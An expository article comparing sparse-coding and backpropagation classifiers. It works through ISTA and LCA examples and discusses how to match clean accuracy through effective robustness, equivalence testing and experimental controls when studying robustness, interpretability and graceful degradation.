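# Sparse coding and backpropagation at equal accuracy: robustness, interpretability and graceful degradation

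## How does sparse coding differ from training by backpropagation?

Sparse coding represents an input, such as a small image, as a weighted sum of a few elements from a larger set. The set is the dictionary, its elements are atoms, and the vector of weights on the atoms is the input's code. Dictionary learning fits the atoms to data so that a few of them are enough to rebuild each input. Backpropagation is the usual way to train a neural network. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and backpropagation computes its gradient with respect to every weight by passing errors backwards through the network. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

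A classifier can use sparse coding or backpropagation, and two classifiers with equal accuracy on test images may still represent those images quite differently internally. A network built on sparse codes could therefore be more robust, easier to interpret or slower to fail under damage than an ordinary network of equal accuracy. Determining whether it is requires knowing how the two networks differ, and the training method is usually only part of the difference.

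Sparse coding in this sense goes back to 1996. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field fitted 192 atoms to 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery. They used no labels and required only that the code preserve the information in the patch and that few of its weights be far from zero. After about 4,000 updates, most atoms had become small oriented patterns, each confined to one place and one range of scales, much like the patterns that excite simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals.

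### The cost that sparse coding minimises

In the form that most later work uses, the cost of representing one input is

E = ½ ‖x − Dr‖² + λ Σᵢ |rᵢ|

Here x is the input, written as a list of pixel values, and D is the dictionary, a matrix whose columns d₁, d₂ and so on are the atoms. The code r has one weight rᵢ for each atom, and the weighted sum of atoms, Dr, is the reconstruction. The residual x − Dr is the part of the input missing from the reconstruction, and ‖x − Dr‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The last term is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by λ, a positive number that sets the penalty for using atoms.

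The absolute value produces exact zeros because it adds a penalty of λ per unit of weight, however small the weight is. An atom that lowers the squared-error term by less than λ per unit of weight therefore gets a weight of zero. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, including the absolute value, with similar results, and the run they illustrated used log(1 + x²). The factor of one half is a convenience that cancels the 2 from differentiating the square, but it also changes the scale of λ. *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* (Beck and Teboulle, 2009) omits the half, so a λ of 0.6 in its formula is equivalent to 0.3 in this one.

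Most versions of sparse coding, including the one in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (Seung, 2022), also hold every atom at length 1. Without that constraint, doubling every atom's length and halving its weight would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the code sparser.

### Finding the code

Nothing in the formula yields r directly, so an algorithm has to search for it. The encoder is whatever computation turns an input into its code, and in classical sparse coding it is a loop. The simplest loop is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. One step computes the residual, takes its dot product with each atom, adds a fraction 1/L of the result to the current code, and then shrinks every weight towards zero by λ/L, stopping at zero. In symbols, with S for the shrinking:

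r ← S(r + (1/L) Dᵀ(x − Dr))

*Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) states that L must exceed the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, the table of dot products between atoms.

Let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) be two atoms for two-pixel inputs. Both have length 1, and their dot product, or overlap, is 0.6. Let the input be x = (1, 0.1), which is close to d₁, and let λ = 0.3. The largest eigenvalue is 1.6, so L = 2 is large enough.

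The code starts at (0, 0), so the residual is the whole input. Its dot products with the atoms are 1 and 0.68. Halving these gives 0.5 and 0.34, and shrinking each by 0.15 leaves a code of (0.35, 0.19), with both atoms active. On the next step, the reconstruction is (0.464, 0.152) and the residual is (0.536, −0.052), whose dot products with the atoms are 0.536 and 0.28. Adding half of each to the code and shrinking by 0.15 again gives (0.468, 0.18). The first weight grows, while the second begins to fall because d₁ now accounts for much of what d₂ matched in the input. The second weight reaches zero at the ninth step and stays there, while the first settles at 0.7.

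The final code, (0.7, 0), has an objective value of 0.26. Weights of 0.925 and 0.125 would reconstruct the input perfectly but give a higher value, 0.315, so sparse coding trades some reconstruction accuracy for an inactive second atom. The loop is needed to find which atoms are active. Once they are known, Seung gives an exact formula for their weights, r₊ = (D₊ᵀD₊)⁻¹(D₊ᵀx − λs₊), where the plus sign restricts everything to active atoms and s₊ holds the signs of their weights. With only d₁ active, the formula reduces to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

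The locally competitive algorithm, or LCA, reaches the same code by a route that looks more like a nerve circuit. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, write it as a layer of units in which unit k has an internal state uₖ, comparable to a neuron's membrane potential, and an output aₖ, which is its weight in the code:

τ duₖ/dt = dₖ·x − Σₙ≠ₖ (dₖ·dₙ) aₙ − uₖ

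The constant τ sets how quickly the states change. The input drives each unit in proportion to its match with the unit's atom, and every other active unit inhibits that unit in proportion to the overlap between their atoms. A unit outputs uₖ − λ if its state uₖ exceeds λ, and zero otherwise. In the two-atom example, the first unit's state settles at 1, so its output is 0.7. The second unit receives a drive of 0.68 minus an inhibition of 0.6 × 0.7, which leaves 0.26. This is below the threshold of 0.3, so the unit outputs zero.

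An ordinary network layer has no such inhibition. It multiplies the input by its weights once and applies a threshold to each unit separately. With the same atoms and threshold, a single pass produces the code (0.7, 0.38), which has a loss of 0.347, compared with 0.26 for the loop's code. Gregor and LeCun describe the same failure with two edge filters of nearly equal orientation. A one-pass encoder activates both, while an iterative encoder keeps the better match active and suppresses the other. They call this suppression "explaining away".

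The loop that infers a sparse code takes time. Beck and Teboulle proved that after k steps of ISTA, the gap between the objective and its minimum shrinks only in proportion to 1/k. Their faster variant, FISTA, improves this to 1/k². To get near-optimal codes for handwritten digits, Seung allowed up to 200,000 ISTA updates with the dictionary frozen.

### Updating the atoms

A learning rule is the formula that training uses to change weights or atoms. Paiton and colleagues train the dictionary with the standard rule, which adds to each atom the residual multiplied by that atom's activity and a step size η.

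Δdₖ = η (x − Dr) rₖ

In the example, the residual is (1, 0.1) − 0.7 × (1, 0) = (0.3, 0.1). With η = 1, far larger than in practice, d₁ changes by 0.7 × (0.3, 0.1) = (0.21, 0.07). Rescaled to length 1, it becomes (0.998, 0.058), which is closer to the direction of the input. The second atom was inactive, so it does not change. Encoding the same input again now gives an objective of 0.257 instead of 0.260. In real training, each update is averaged over many inputs (Paiton and colleagues used batches of 100). Encoding and updating alternate until the atoms stop changing.

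### One step of backpropagation on the same input

Suppose a two-layer classifier uses the same two vectors as its first-layer weights. Each hidden unit takes the dot product of its weights with the input and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. For x = (1, 0.1), the hidden activities are 1 and 0.68. The classifier has two classes, A and B, and its output layer initially uses the first activity as the score for A and the second as the score for B. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities of 0.579 for A and 0.421 for B.

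Suppose the correct class is B. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. With this loss, the error at each output is the probability minus the target, so the error is 0.579 − 0 = 0.579 for A and 0.421 − 1 = −0.579 for B. The backward pass multiplies these errors by the output weights, giving errors of 0.579 at the first hidden unit and −0.579 at the second. Both units were above zero, so the ReLU leaves the errors unchanged.

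The gradient for a hidden unit's weights is the unit's error times the input. With a step size of 1 again, the first weight vector moves from (1, 0) to (0.421, −0.058) and the second from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.179, 0.858). Each output weight also changes by an error times a hidden activity. After this one oversized step, the network gives class B a probability of 0.91.

If the correct class had been A, both hidden vectors would have moved in the opposite direction. The dictionary update would have been the same, because it doesn't use the label. Seung compared his sparse codes with a full-size version of this network, with 784 hidden units and ten outputs, which correctly classified 97.7% of held-out handwritten digits.

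### Objective, encoder and learning rule

The two worked examples differ in objective, encoder and learning rule, and the phrase "sparse coding versus backpropagation" conflates these differences. The sparse coding example learns to reconstruct its input, encodes it through a loop in which units inhibit each other, and updates its weights locally by multiplying a residual by an activity. The backpropagation example learns to classify its input, encodes it in a single pass without inhibition, and updates its weights by sending an error back through a layer.

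The difference in learning rules is the easiest of these to overstate, because residual times activity is itself a gradient step on the cost E. Changing an atom affects E directly, through the reconstruction, and indirectly, by changing the code. But the loop has already brought the code to the minimum of E, where a small change in the code has no first-order effect, so the indirect effect adds nothing to the gradient and no error needs to be sent back through the encoder. A one-pass encoder is not guaranteed to reach that minimum (its code in the example was well above it), so training it on E requires sending errors back through it. The choice of encoder therefore largely determines whether backpropagation is needed.

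Researchers disagree about whether the dictionary update is local. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) defines a learning rule as local if each connection changes according to activity available at that connection, and classifies dictionary learning as a global optimisation with "no locality constraint". Olshausen and Field had claimed a "local network implementation" for both their encoder and their learning rule. Both descriptions are defensible. The weight between a pixel and a unit changes according to only the residual at that pixel and the activity of that unit. But the residual is what remains at the pixel after subtracting the contributions of all active atoms, so a physical circuit would need to compute it somewhere and deliver it to the connection.

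Researchers have combined the three choices in many ways. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps the objective of sparse coding but changes the other two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which a one-pass encoder produces the code, a dictionary rebuilds the input from it, and backpropagation trains both on squared error plus λ times the sum of absolute code values. The inputs are usually the internal activations of a language model, for which a separate search per input would be too slow. Some variants drop the penalty and have the encoder keep only the k largest values, so the encoder enforces sparsity instead of the objective.

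Gregor and LeCun's network copies the structure of a few ISTA steps, including inhibition, but learns the matrices by backpropagation through those steps to reproduce optimal codes computed beforehand. A version based on another search algorithm, coordinate descent, needed a tenth of that algorithm's computation to reach the same approximation error. By contrast, Ramos and colleagues examine Competitive Sparse Codes, a method with no overall loss function. Units compete in groups, and the weights of each group's winner change according to the correlation between its activity and its input.

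Sparse-coding classifiers are nearly always mixtures too, since a dictionary alone doesn't assign labels. Paiton and colleagues trained an LCA layer without labels, then trained a classifier of one or two layers on its codes by minimising cross-entropy. The update for a one-layer classifier is again an error times an activity, and no error has to pass backwards through other layers. Training a two-layer classifier this way is full backpropagation.

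| System | Objective | Encoder | Learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sparse coding (Olshausen and Field) | Reconstruction, sparse code | Iterative | Residual times activity |
| LCA classifier (Paiton and colleagues) | Reconstruction for the atoms, classification for the readout | Iterative | Residual times activity for the atoms, gradient of the classification loss for the readout |
| Learned ISTA (Gregor and LeCun) | Match to precomputed sparse codes | A few fixed steps with inhibition | Backpropagation |
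| Sparse autoencoder (Barez and colleagues) | Reconstruction, sparse code | One pass | Backpropagation |
| Competitive Sparse Codes (Ramos and colleagues) | No overall loss | One winner per group | Correlation of input and activity |
| Two-layer classifier (Seung) | Classification | One pass | Backpropagation |

The LCA classifier differs from an ordinary network in the objective, encoder and learning rule of its first layer, so a difference in behaviour could come from any of the three. In one experiment, Paiton and colleagues narrowed the comparison by giving LCA units and plain linear units identical input weights, so that only the encoder differed.

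### Robustness, interpretability and graceful degradation

Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when its input changes in ways that should not alter the answer. The change may be an adversarial perturbation (a small change chosen to make the model err), a corruption such as noise or blur that is not designed to fool the model, or a distortion (a slight geometric warp). Some studies instead measure the stability of the code, which can change considerably even when the label stays the same.

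Barez and colleagues define interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. For a single representation, this means asking whether a person can say what a unit responds to and correctly predict its response to new inputs. Selectivity, or how narrow a range of inputs strongly activates a unit, is easier to measure and is often used in place of interpretability, although a unit may respond to a narrow set of inputs that nobody can describe.

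Graceful degradation means that accuracy falls gradually as damage to the input or the network increases. Establishing it requires measuring accuracy at several levels of damage.

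## What does "equal accuracy" mean, and how is it achieved?

A classifier's accuracy on damaged inputs depends heavily on its accuracy on unaltered test data (its clean accuracy). A network that recognises more clean digits usually recognises more noisy ones too, whatever its internal representation. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that higher clean accuracy explained many apparent gains in robustness. Changing the architecture, for example, added little robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicted.

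If two networks differ in clean accuracy, a difference in robustness can't be attributed to their representations. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared learning rules by how well the resulting networks match activity in the human visual cortex. The backpropagation network classified 75.0% of test images correctly and the predictive-coding network 56.7%, so the two differed in accuracy as well as learning rule.

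Two models have matched accuracy when their accuracies on clean data differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts the usual test on held-out data with stress tests, which examine a model's outputs on specially designed inputs. Models with matched accuracy on the usual test can still differ on stress tests.

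### Absolute and retained accuracy

Suppose noise lowers one classifier's accuracy from 95% to 70% and another's from 90% to 70%. The two are equally accurate on noisy images, so a user who has only noisy images has no reason to prefer either, but a user who also has clean images is better off with the first.

Retained accuracy, which is accuracy under damage divided by clean accuracy, ranks the two models differently. The 95% model retains 70/95, or 74%, and the 90% model retains 70/90, or 78%. This is a reasonable measure of how much of its ability a model loses, but it favours models with low clean accuracy. A ten-class model that guesses at random scores 10% with or without noise, so it retains 100%. Subtracting the 10% expected from guessing from both accuracies before dividing gives 71% and 75% in the example. With that correction, a model that guesses no longer scores 100%, but the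 90% model still scores higher than the 95% model.

If both models had started at 95%, retained accuracy would be calculated by dividing by 95% for each, so it would rank them in the same order as absolute accuracy. Matching the models' starting accuracy therefore makes the choice of measure matter much less.

### Effective robustness

When two models can't be matched on clean accuracy, researchers can still correct for it. Taori and colleagues write that clean accuracy "acts as a confounder". In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% on altered data and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the altered data, but it started ten points higher, and they want a measure by which the first is more robust.

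Their measure, effective robustness, is a model's accuracy under the altered conditions minus the accuracy that its clean accuracy predicts:

ρ = accuracy under shift − β(clean accuracy)

The function β comes from a line fitted to ordinary models (78 in this study). The line fits well only after each accuracy p is converted to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

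Suppose such a line has a slope of 1 and predicts 60% accuracy under noise for a model with 90% clean accuracy. It then predicts 76% for a model with 95%. Both models in the earlier example reached 70% under noise, so the 90% model has an effective robustness of 70 − 60 = 10 points, and the 95% model has one of 70 − 76 = −6 points. Any rising line would give the 90% model the higher effective robustness, because it predicts lower accuracy under noise for that model.

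That doesn't make the 90% model more useful. Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, for cases in which one model is a modified version of another. It is the change in accuracy under the altered conditions. If somebody had made the 90% model by modifying the 95% model, its relative robustness would be zero, because the modification would have lowered accuracy by five points on clean images without raising it on noisy ones. Similarly, on a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the relative robustness of those based on one common architecture, ResNet50, averaged −8.5 points.

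Effective robustness is a reliable measure only when the fitted line matches the data well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found very close fits for many kinds of change. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, clean accuracy accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set and 99.0% on images with artificial fog. It accounted for only 44% under Gaussian noise, which alters every pixel independently, but 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% clean accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95%. Miller and colleagues also expect the line to fail when an adversary who knows the model chooses the change.

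These exceptions matter for sparse coding because Paiton and colleagues expect its advantage to appear under noise and adversarial perturbations, where there may be no reliable trend line to subtract. Direct matching is better in those cases, and it requires several trained copies of each model because equally accurate models can differ greatly when the trend is weak.

The choice of clean test also matters when models were trained on different data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on CIFAR-10 with models trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the only clean test, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on a new test set. With ImageNet as the only clean test, the CIFAR-10 models appeared more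 robust instead. When the prediction used clean accuracy on both datasets, the ImageNet models' advantage shrank to 0.6 points. Comparing a dictionary fitted to one collection of photographs with a network trained on another raises the same problem.

### Setting an equivalence margin

Accuracy measured on a test set differs by chance from the accuracy over all images of the same kind. The typical size of this difference is the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for accuracy p on n images. Seung's two-layer network reached 97.7% on handwritten digits. At that accuracy, the standard error for a test set of 10,000 images is √(0.977 × 0.023/10,000) = 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points.

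Suppose a sparse-coding classifier scores 97.2% on the same images. The gap is only half a point, but it means 280 errors against 230, or 22% more. If each model had its own 10,000 test images, the standard error of the gap would be 0.22 points. Because the models share the images, only the images that exactly one model classifies correctly contribute to the gap.

Suppose only the backpropagation network is right on 100 images, and only the sparse-coding classifier is right on 50. The paired standard error is √(100 + 50 − 50²/10,000)/10,000, or 0.12 points. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the 0.50-point gap, from 0.30 to 0.70 points. The networks almost certainly differ in accuracy, but whether they differ by enough to matter depends on the margin.

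The usual significance test can't establish equality, because it may miss a real difference if the test set is small. The standard alternative is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. Its starting assumption is that the true gap is at least as large as the margin δ, in one direction or the other, and two models count as equivalent only if the data reject both possibilities. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives a convenient form of the rule, in which two models are equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. The half-point gap above fails with a margin of 0.5 points and passes with a margin of 1.

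The choice of margin therefore decides the result, and is easy to abuse. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends setting the margin before seeing the data and basing it on something substantive, such as a known noise floor, instead of a round number. It also uses a 95% interval, which is slightly stricter than the usual TOST rule. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two networks for classifying images of the digestive tract, sets a margin of 3 points because a doctor reviews the outputs and would not find a smaller difference clinically meaningful. It also reports the smallest margin at which the models would pass, so readers can apply their own. In the digit example, the smallest passing margin is 0.70.

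A margin of three points might suit a clinic, but it would be far too loose for a study of robustness, where the margin should be small enough that the remaining gap in clean accuracy could not have produced the robustness difference of interest. A fitted slope like β gives a rough conversion from a gap in clean accuracy to a difference in robustness.

A tight margin needs many test images. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the number required for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when two models are in fact equally accurate:

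n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / δ)²

Here d is the share of items on which exactly one of the two models is right. In the digit example, d is 0.015, so a margin of 0.5 points requires about 3,700 images. Halving the margin to 0.25 points quadruples that to about 14,800, more than the 10,000 available. If the true gap is not zero, even more images are needed.

Published claims of equivalence rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as its original, and none came with a numerical margin set in advance. Compression reduces the storage a model needs, usually by keeping its weights at lower precision. In one controlled experiment, the scores of two compressed versions of the same model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, yet on 17.7% of the problems exactly one version was right. Testing for equivalence within a margin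 of 2 points would have required 2,730 problems.

So far the test covers only one trained copy of each model. A general claim about sparse coding and backpropagation is about the training procedures, which produce a different model for each random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training images). For such a claim, the unit of analysis should be the training run.

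Suppose an experimenter trains both models with five seeds, and for each seed gives both models the same data split and image order. The backpropagation network leads by 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 points, a mean of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.07. With only five differences, the multiplier for a 90% interval is 2.13 instead of 1.645, so the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.55 points. This extends slightly beyond a margin of 0.5, so the models fail the test. After further tuning, fresh runs give differences of 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.0 and 0.1. The new interval, from −0.05 to 0.25, is within the margin, so the models pass.

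Tuning should use separate validation data, and the final test should be run only once, because tuning repeatedly until the test passes would defeat its purpose. If the runs have nothing in common across models, there is no basis for pairing them by seed and subtracting their accuracies. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* treats such runs as independent groups and uses Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances. Adding seeds doesn't remove the error from a limited test set, since every run uses the same images, so a cautious analysis resamples both images and seeds.

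### Accuracy near 100%

Matching two networks' accuracy on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, looks easier than it is. Most networks with a hidden layer score above 95%, so almost any two will be within a few percentage points of each other. A one-point margin could treat 98.5% and 97.7% as equal, although the first network makes 150 errors per 10,000 images and the second makes 230.

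A small gap in clean accuracy near 100% can also predict a large gap under damage. Suppose clean and corrupted accuracy are related by a line with a slope of 1 in log-odds, and a clean accuracy of 97.7% predicts 80% under corruption. A clean accuracy of 97.2% then predicts 76.6%, so a half-point difference in clean accuracy produces a 3.4-point difference in apparent robustness. On the same line, the half-point between 75.0% and 74.5% predicts a difference of less than half a point under corruption. Real datasets won't follow this line exactly, but the distortion comes from the shape of the scale and will appear wherever accuracy is close to its ceiling.

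Even a strict match on MNIST is weak evidence that two representations are equally capable, because many different features separate the digits well enough and the test set has few hard cases. In the digit example, everything known about the difference between the models came from 150 images. A study would be more informative if it matched the models on a harder dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and set the margin on MNIST in errors or log-odds instead of percentage points.

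### Ways to match two models

The most direct method is to choose an accuracy that both models can reach and adjust their settings until each is close to it on validation data. Since the weaker model limits the target, this usually means holding the stronger one below its best accuracy. However, a setting that changes accuracy may also change robustness. In sparse coding, the obvious setting to adjust is λ, the penalty on active atoms, but λ also controls the sparsity whose effects the study is supposed to measure.

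How much the choice of tuning method matters depends on the kind of damage tested. When Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation and optimisation settings on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the newly collected test set stayed on the usual line relating it to accuracy on the original test set. Their mathematical model, however, predicts that ridge regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights, can improve robustness to plain Gaussian noise more than clean accuracy would suggest. A network whose accuracy was lowered with ridge regularisation to match another's might therefore appear robust to noise because of the regularisation.

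Stopping the stronger model's training early takes less work, since the experimenter only has to save copies during training and pick one with the right accuracy. But the model's representation is still changing then. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked how robustness changed as image networks that had already learned from a large dataset were fine-tuned, or trained further, on a new task. On a set of everyday photographs, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under adversarial attack peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. An experimenter who stopped near the peak would record about two and a half times the robustness of the finished network.

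Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found a similar rise and fall on newly collected photographs with no adversary involved. Networks pretrained on another dataset gained effective robustness midway through fine-tuning and had usually lost it by the end. Networks trained from scratch never showed a significant amount. This agrees with Miller and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 networks stayed on the line after every epoch, or pass through the data. Early stopping therefore seems fairly safe for networks trained from scratch and tested on new photographs. It is much riskier for pretrained networks, and the fine-tuning results are good reason for caution with adversarial tests.

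Early stopping also affects the two methods differently. It interrupts the training of every layer in a backpropagation network, but when a sparse coding classifier is trained on a finished dictionary, it interrupts only the classifier's training.

Another option is to shrink the stronger model, by giving it fewer units or compressing it. This lets training finish, but it changes the number of parameters and may leave fewer spare units to compensate when some fail, which would bias a study of graceful degradation. Compression can also change a model's answers substantially while leaving its accuracy the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with compressed versions of similar accuracy and found that many answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The compressed models were also significantly worse at writing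 free-form answers. Singh found 145 comparisons in public records in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original. In 128 of them, the two models got different sets of items right.

The remaining approach avoids choosing a single pair by training each method at many settings, plotting robustness against clean accuracy for every resulting model, and comparing the curves where they cover the same accuracies. Li and colleagues did this for seven fine-tuning methods, with 231 models and about 2,100 adversarial tests. For each method, they kept the models that no other model of that method beat on both accuracy and robustness (the Pareto frontier), then compared the areas under these frontiers. The ranking depended on the task. A method that changes only the network's bias terms did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with an area more than 75% above average, while a method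 that inserts small trainable modules did best on two more complex datasets.

Producing these curves requires training many models, and reducing them to a single area can mislead. The area gives weight to accuracies at which nobody would use the model, and it hides where two curves cross. Each extra model trained can also improve a frontier, so the method that received more attempts has an advantage. It's better to show the curves and report the gap between them at a few accuracies chosen beforehand.

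Curves are the most convincing approach where the budget allows, because they show whether a result depends on the particular match. A smaller study can get part of the benefit by matching accuracy in two ways, such as early stopping and reducing the number of units. If sparse coding is more robust in only one comparison, the matching procedure is probably responsible.

### What else to hold equal

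Two models can have matched accuracy and still differ in ways that have nothing to do with sparse coding.

| Control | How to hold it equal |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Use the same number of trainable weights |
| Training data | Use the same images, including any unlabelled ones |
| Augmentation | Apply the same crops, flips and added noise during training |
| Labels | Add a control network whose hidden layer also learns without labels |
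| Confidence calibration | Rescale the output scores on validation data |
| Inference compute | Count the operations per image and add a comparison at equal cost |
| Tuning effort | Allow the same number of trial runs and select the best in the same way |
| Preprocessing and scoring | Use the same code for both models |

A dictionary needs no labels, so it can easily learn from extra images that the ordinary classifier never sees. Taori and colleagues found that training on more diverse data was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural changes, so the robustness of a dictionary trained on a larger collection might come from the data rather than from sparse coding. The ordinary classifier has extra information too, because usually only its hidden units learn from labels. Adding a network that learns by backpropagation to reconstruct the same images, with a classifier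 trained afterwards, helps separate the effect of the reconstruction objective from that of sparse coding.

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Doubling all of a model's output scores leaves every predicted class unchanged but makes the model more confident. In the earlier two-class example, it would raise the probability of class A from 0.579 to 0.655. Some attacks continue until the model is, say, 90% confident in a wrong class, which with two classes takes a score gap of about 2.2. After doubling, an attacker needs a gap of only 1.1 in the original scores, so the model looks easier to fool although its decisions are the same. Paiton and colleagues matched their models on calibration and number of trainable weights, and describe the models' validation accuracy as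 "comparable".

Sparse coding and backpropagation usually can't be matched on both parameters and compute. A hundred steps of ISTA require about 200 multiplications by the dictionary, while a one-pass layer of the same size requires one multiplication by its weights. With equal parameters, sparse coding therefore uses far more computation per image. With equal computation, the backpropagation model could be a much larger network or many small ones whose predictions are averaged. Reporting both comparisons is fairer than reporting only one.

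Scoring code can affect measured accuracy more than any other factor. When Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a language model's text, measured accuracy on the same outputs rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Image classifiers have simpler outputs, but using a different crop or brightness scale for each model could still invalidate an accuracy match.

Even with all these controls, comparing a matched pair can't show whether the encoder or the learning rule causes a difference. That requires a crossed design that trains each encoder under each learning rule.

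## Are sparse codes harder to fool with adversarial perturbations?

An attacker with full knowledge of a network can fool it using gradients, which are also used to train it. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and repeats. Ordinary classifiers have almost no resistance to this. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports that an undefended image classifier was right on 92.66% of clean images and on none of the attacked ones, although the attack changed no pixel by more than 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%.

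This test uses an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel. An ℓ2 limit caps the length of the whole perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the tested model, a transfer attack uses a perturbation computed on another model, and a query attack uses only the tested model's outputs. Sparse coding networks have resisted transfer attacks well. The evidence on white-box attacks is mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers ran them.

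### How inhibition redirects an attack

Paiton and colleagues use a unit's iso-response surface, the set of all inputs that produce the same output from that unit, to explain why sparse codes might resist attack. These surfaces are flat in a one-pass layer, but inhibition between units bends them.

The two-atom example from earlier, with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 0.3, shows how. In a one-pass encoder, the first unit's output is x₁ − 0.3 whatever the value of x₂, so the inputs (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.5) both produce 0.7. With inhibition, the second unit becomes active once x₂ exceeds 0.15, and the first unit's output becomes x₁ − 0.75x₂ − 0.1875, which is 0.4375 for the input (1, 0.5). To keep the output at 0.7, x₁ would have to rise to 1.2625, so the line of equal response bends away from the origin.

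Paiton and colleagues looked for this bending in LCA networks trained on natural images. For each network size, they picked 100 units, took 600 two-dimensional slices of image space through each unit's atom, and recorded the unit's response to 900 inputs per slice. The surfaces bent away from the origin in nearly all the slices relevant to the data. The bending was stronger in networks with more units per pixel.

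The quickest way to change a unit's output is to move the input perpendicular to the unit's iso-response surface. Starting from (1, 0.5), an attack to raise the one-pass unit's output moves the input along (1, 0), parallel to d₁. An attack on the LCA unit moves it along (0.8, −0.6), which brings it closer to the line through d₁. Once x₂ falls to 0.15 and the second unit is silent, the attack continues along d₁. An attack on a sparse code therefore has to make the input look more like the atoms it activates, and a person should be able to see the difference.

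This argument concerns the direction of a perturbation, and Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly address size. In the example, competition makes the first unit more sensitive to the most effective perturbation. A perturbation of length 0.21 raises its output by 0.2625, while the one-pass unit needs a length of 0.2625 for the same increase.

Bent surfaces don't necessarily move the boundary between classes either. Suppose a classifier chooses class A if the first unit has the larger output and class B if the second does. Where both units are active, the first output minus the second is x₁ − 2x₂ with inhibition and 0.4 × (x₁ − 2x₂) without it. Both networks switch class on the line x₁ = 2x₂, which is 0.36 away from the input (1, 0.1). Near that line, inhibition only makes the score gap 2.5 times as large, which calibration would cancel. Any advantage in a real network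 has to come from how a large dictionary is arranged and how the classifier uses it, so we can't tell from the geometry of single units whether there is one.

### The matched attack experiment

Paiton and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST and on a reduced version of CIFAR-10, with the photographs converted to grayscale and cropped to 28 × 28 pixels. They trained eight pairs of fully connected networks. One network in each pair was an LCA classifier of the kind described earlier. The other had the same number of trainable weights but used leaky ReLU units (which pass a small fraction of negative values) and learned every layer from labels. Paiton and colleagues report these accuracies in their appendix:

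| Data | Layers | First-layer units | With LCA | Without LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 768 | 98.45% | 98.40% |
| MNIST | 2 | 1,568 | 98.76% | 98.04% |
| MNIST | 3 | 768 | 98.58% | 98.10% |
| MNIST | 3 | 1,568 | 98.60% | 98.16% |
| CIFAR-10, grayscale | 2 | 1,568 | 56% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, grayscale | 2 | 3,136 | 59% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, grayscale | 3 | 1,568 | 68% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, grayscale | 3 | 3,136 | 69% | 70% |

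The LCA networks were more accurate in every MNIST pair and less accurate in every CIFAR-10 pair. On 10,000 test images, the first MNIST pair would pass an equivalence test with a margin of half a percentage point, and the other three MNIST pairs would fail it, regardless of how the two networks' errors overlapped. In the second pair, for example, the LCA network made 124 errors and its partner made 196. The experiment is one of the better matched in this literature, but only one of its eight pairs meets this strict standard.

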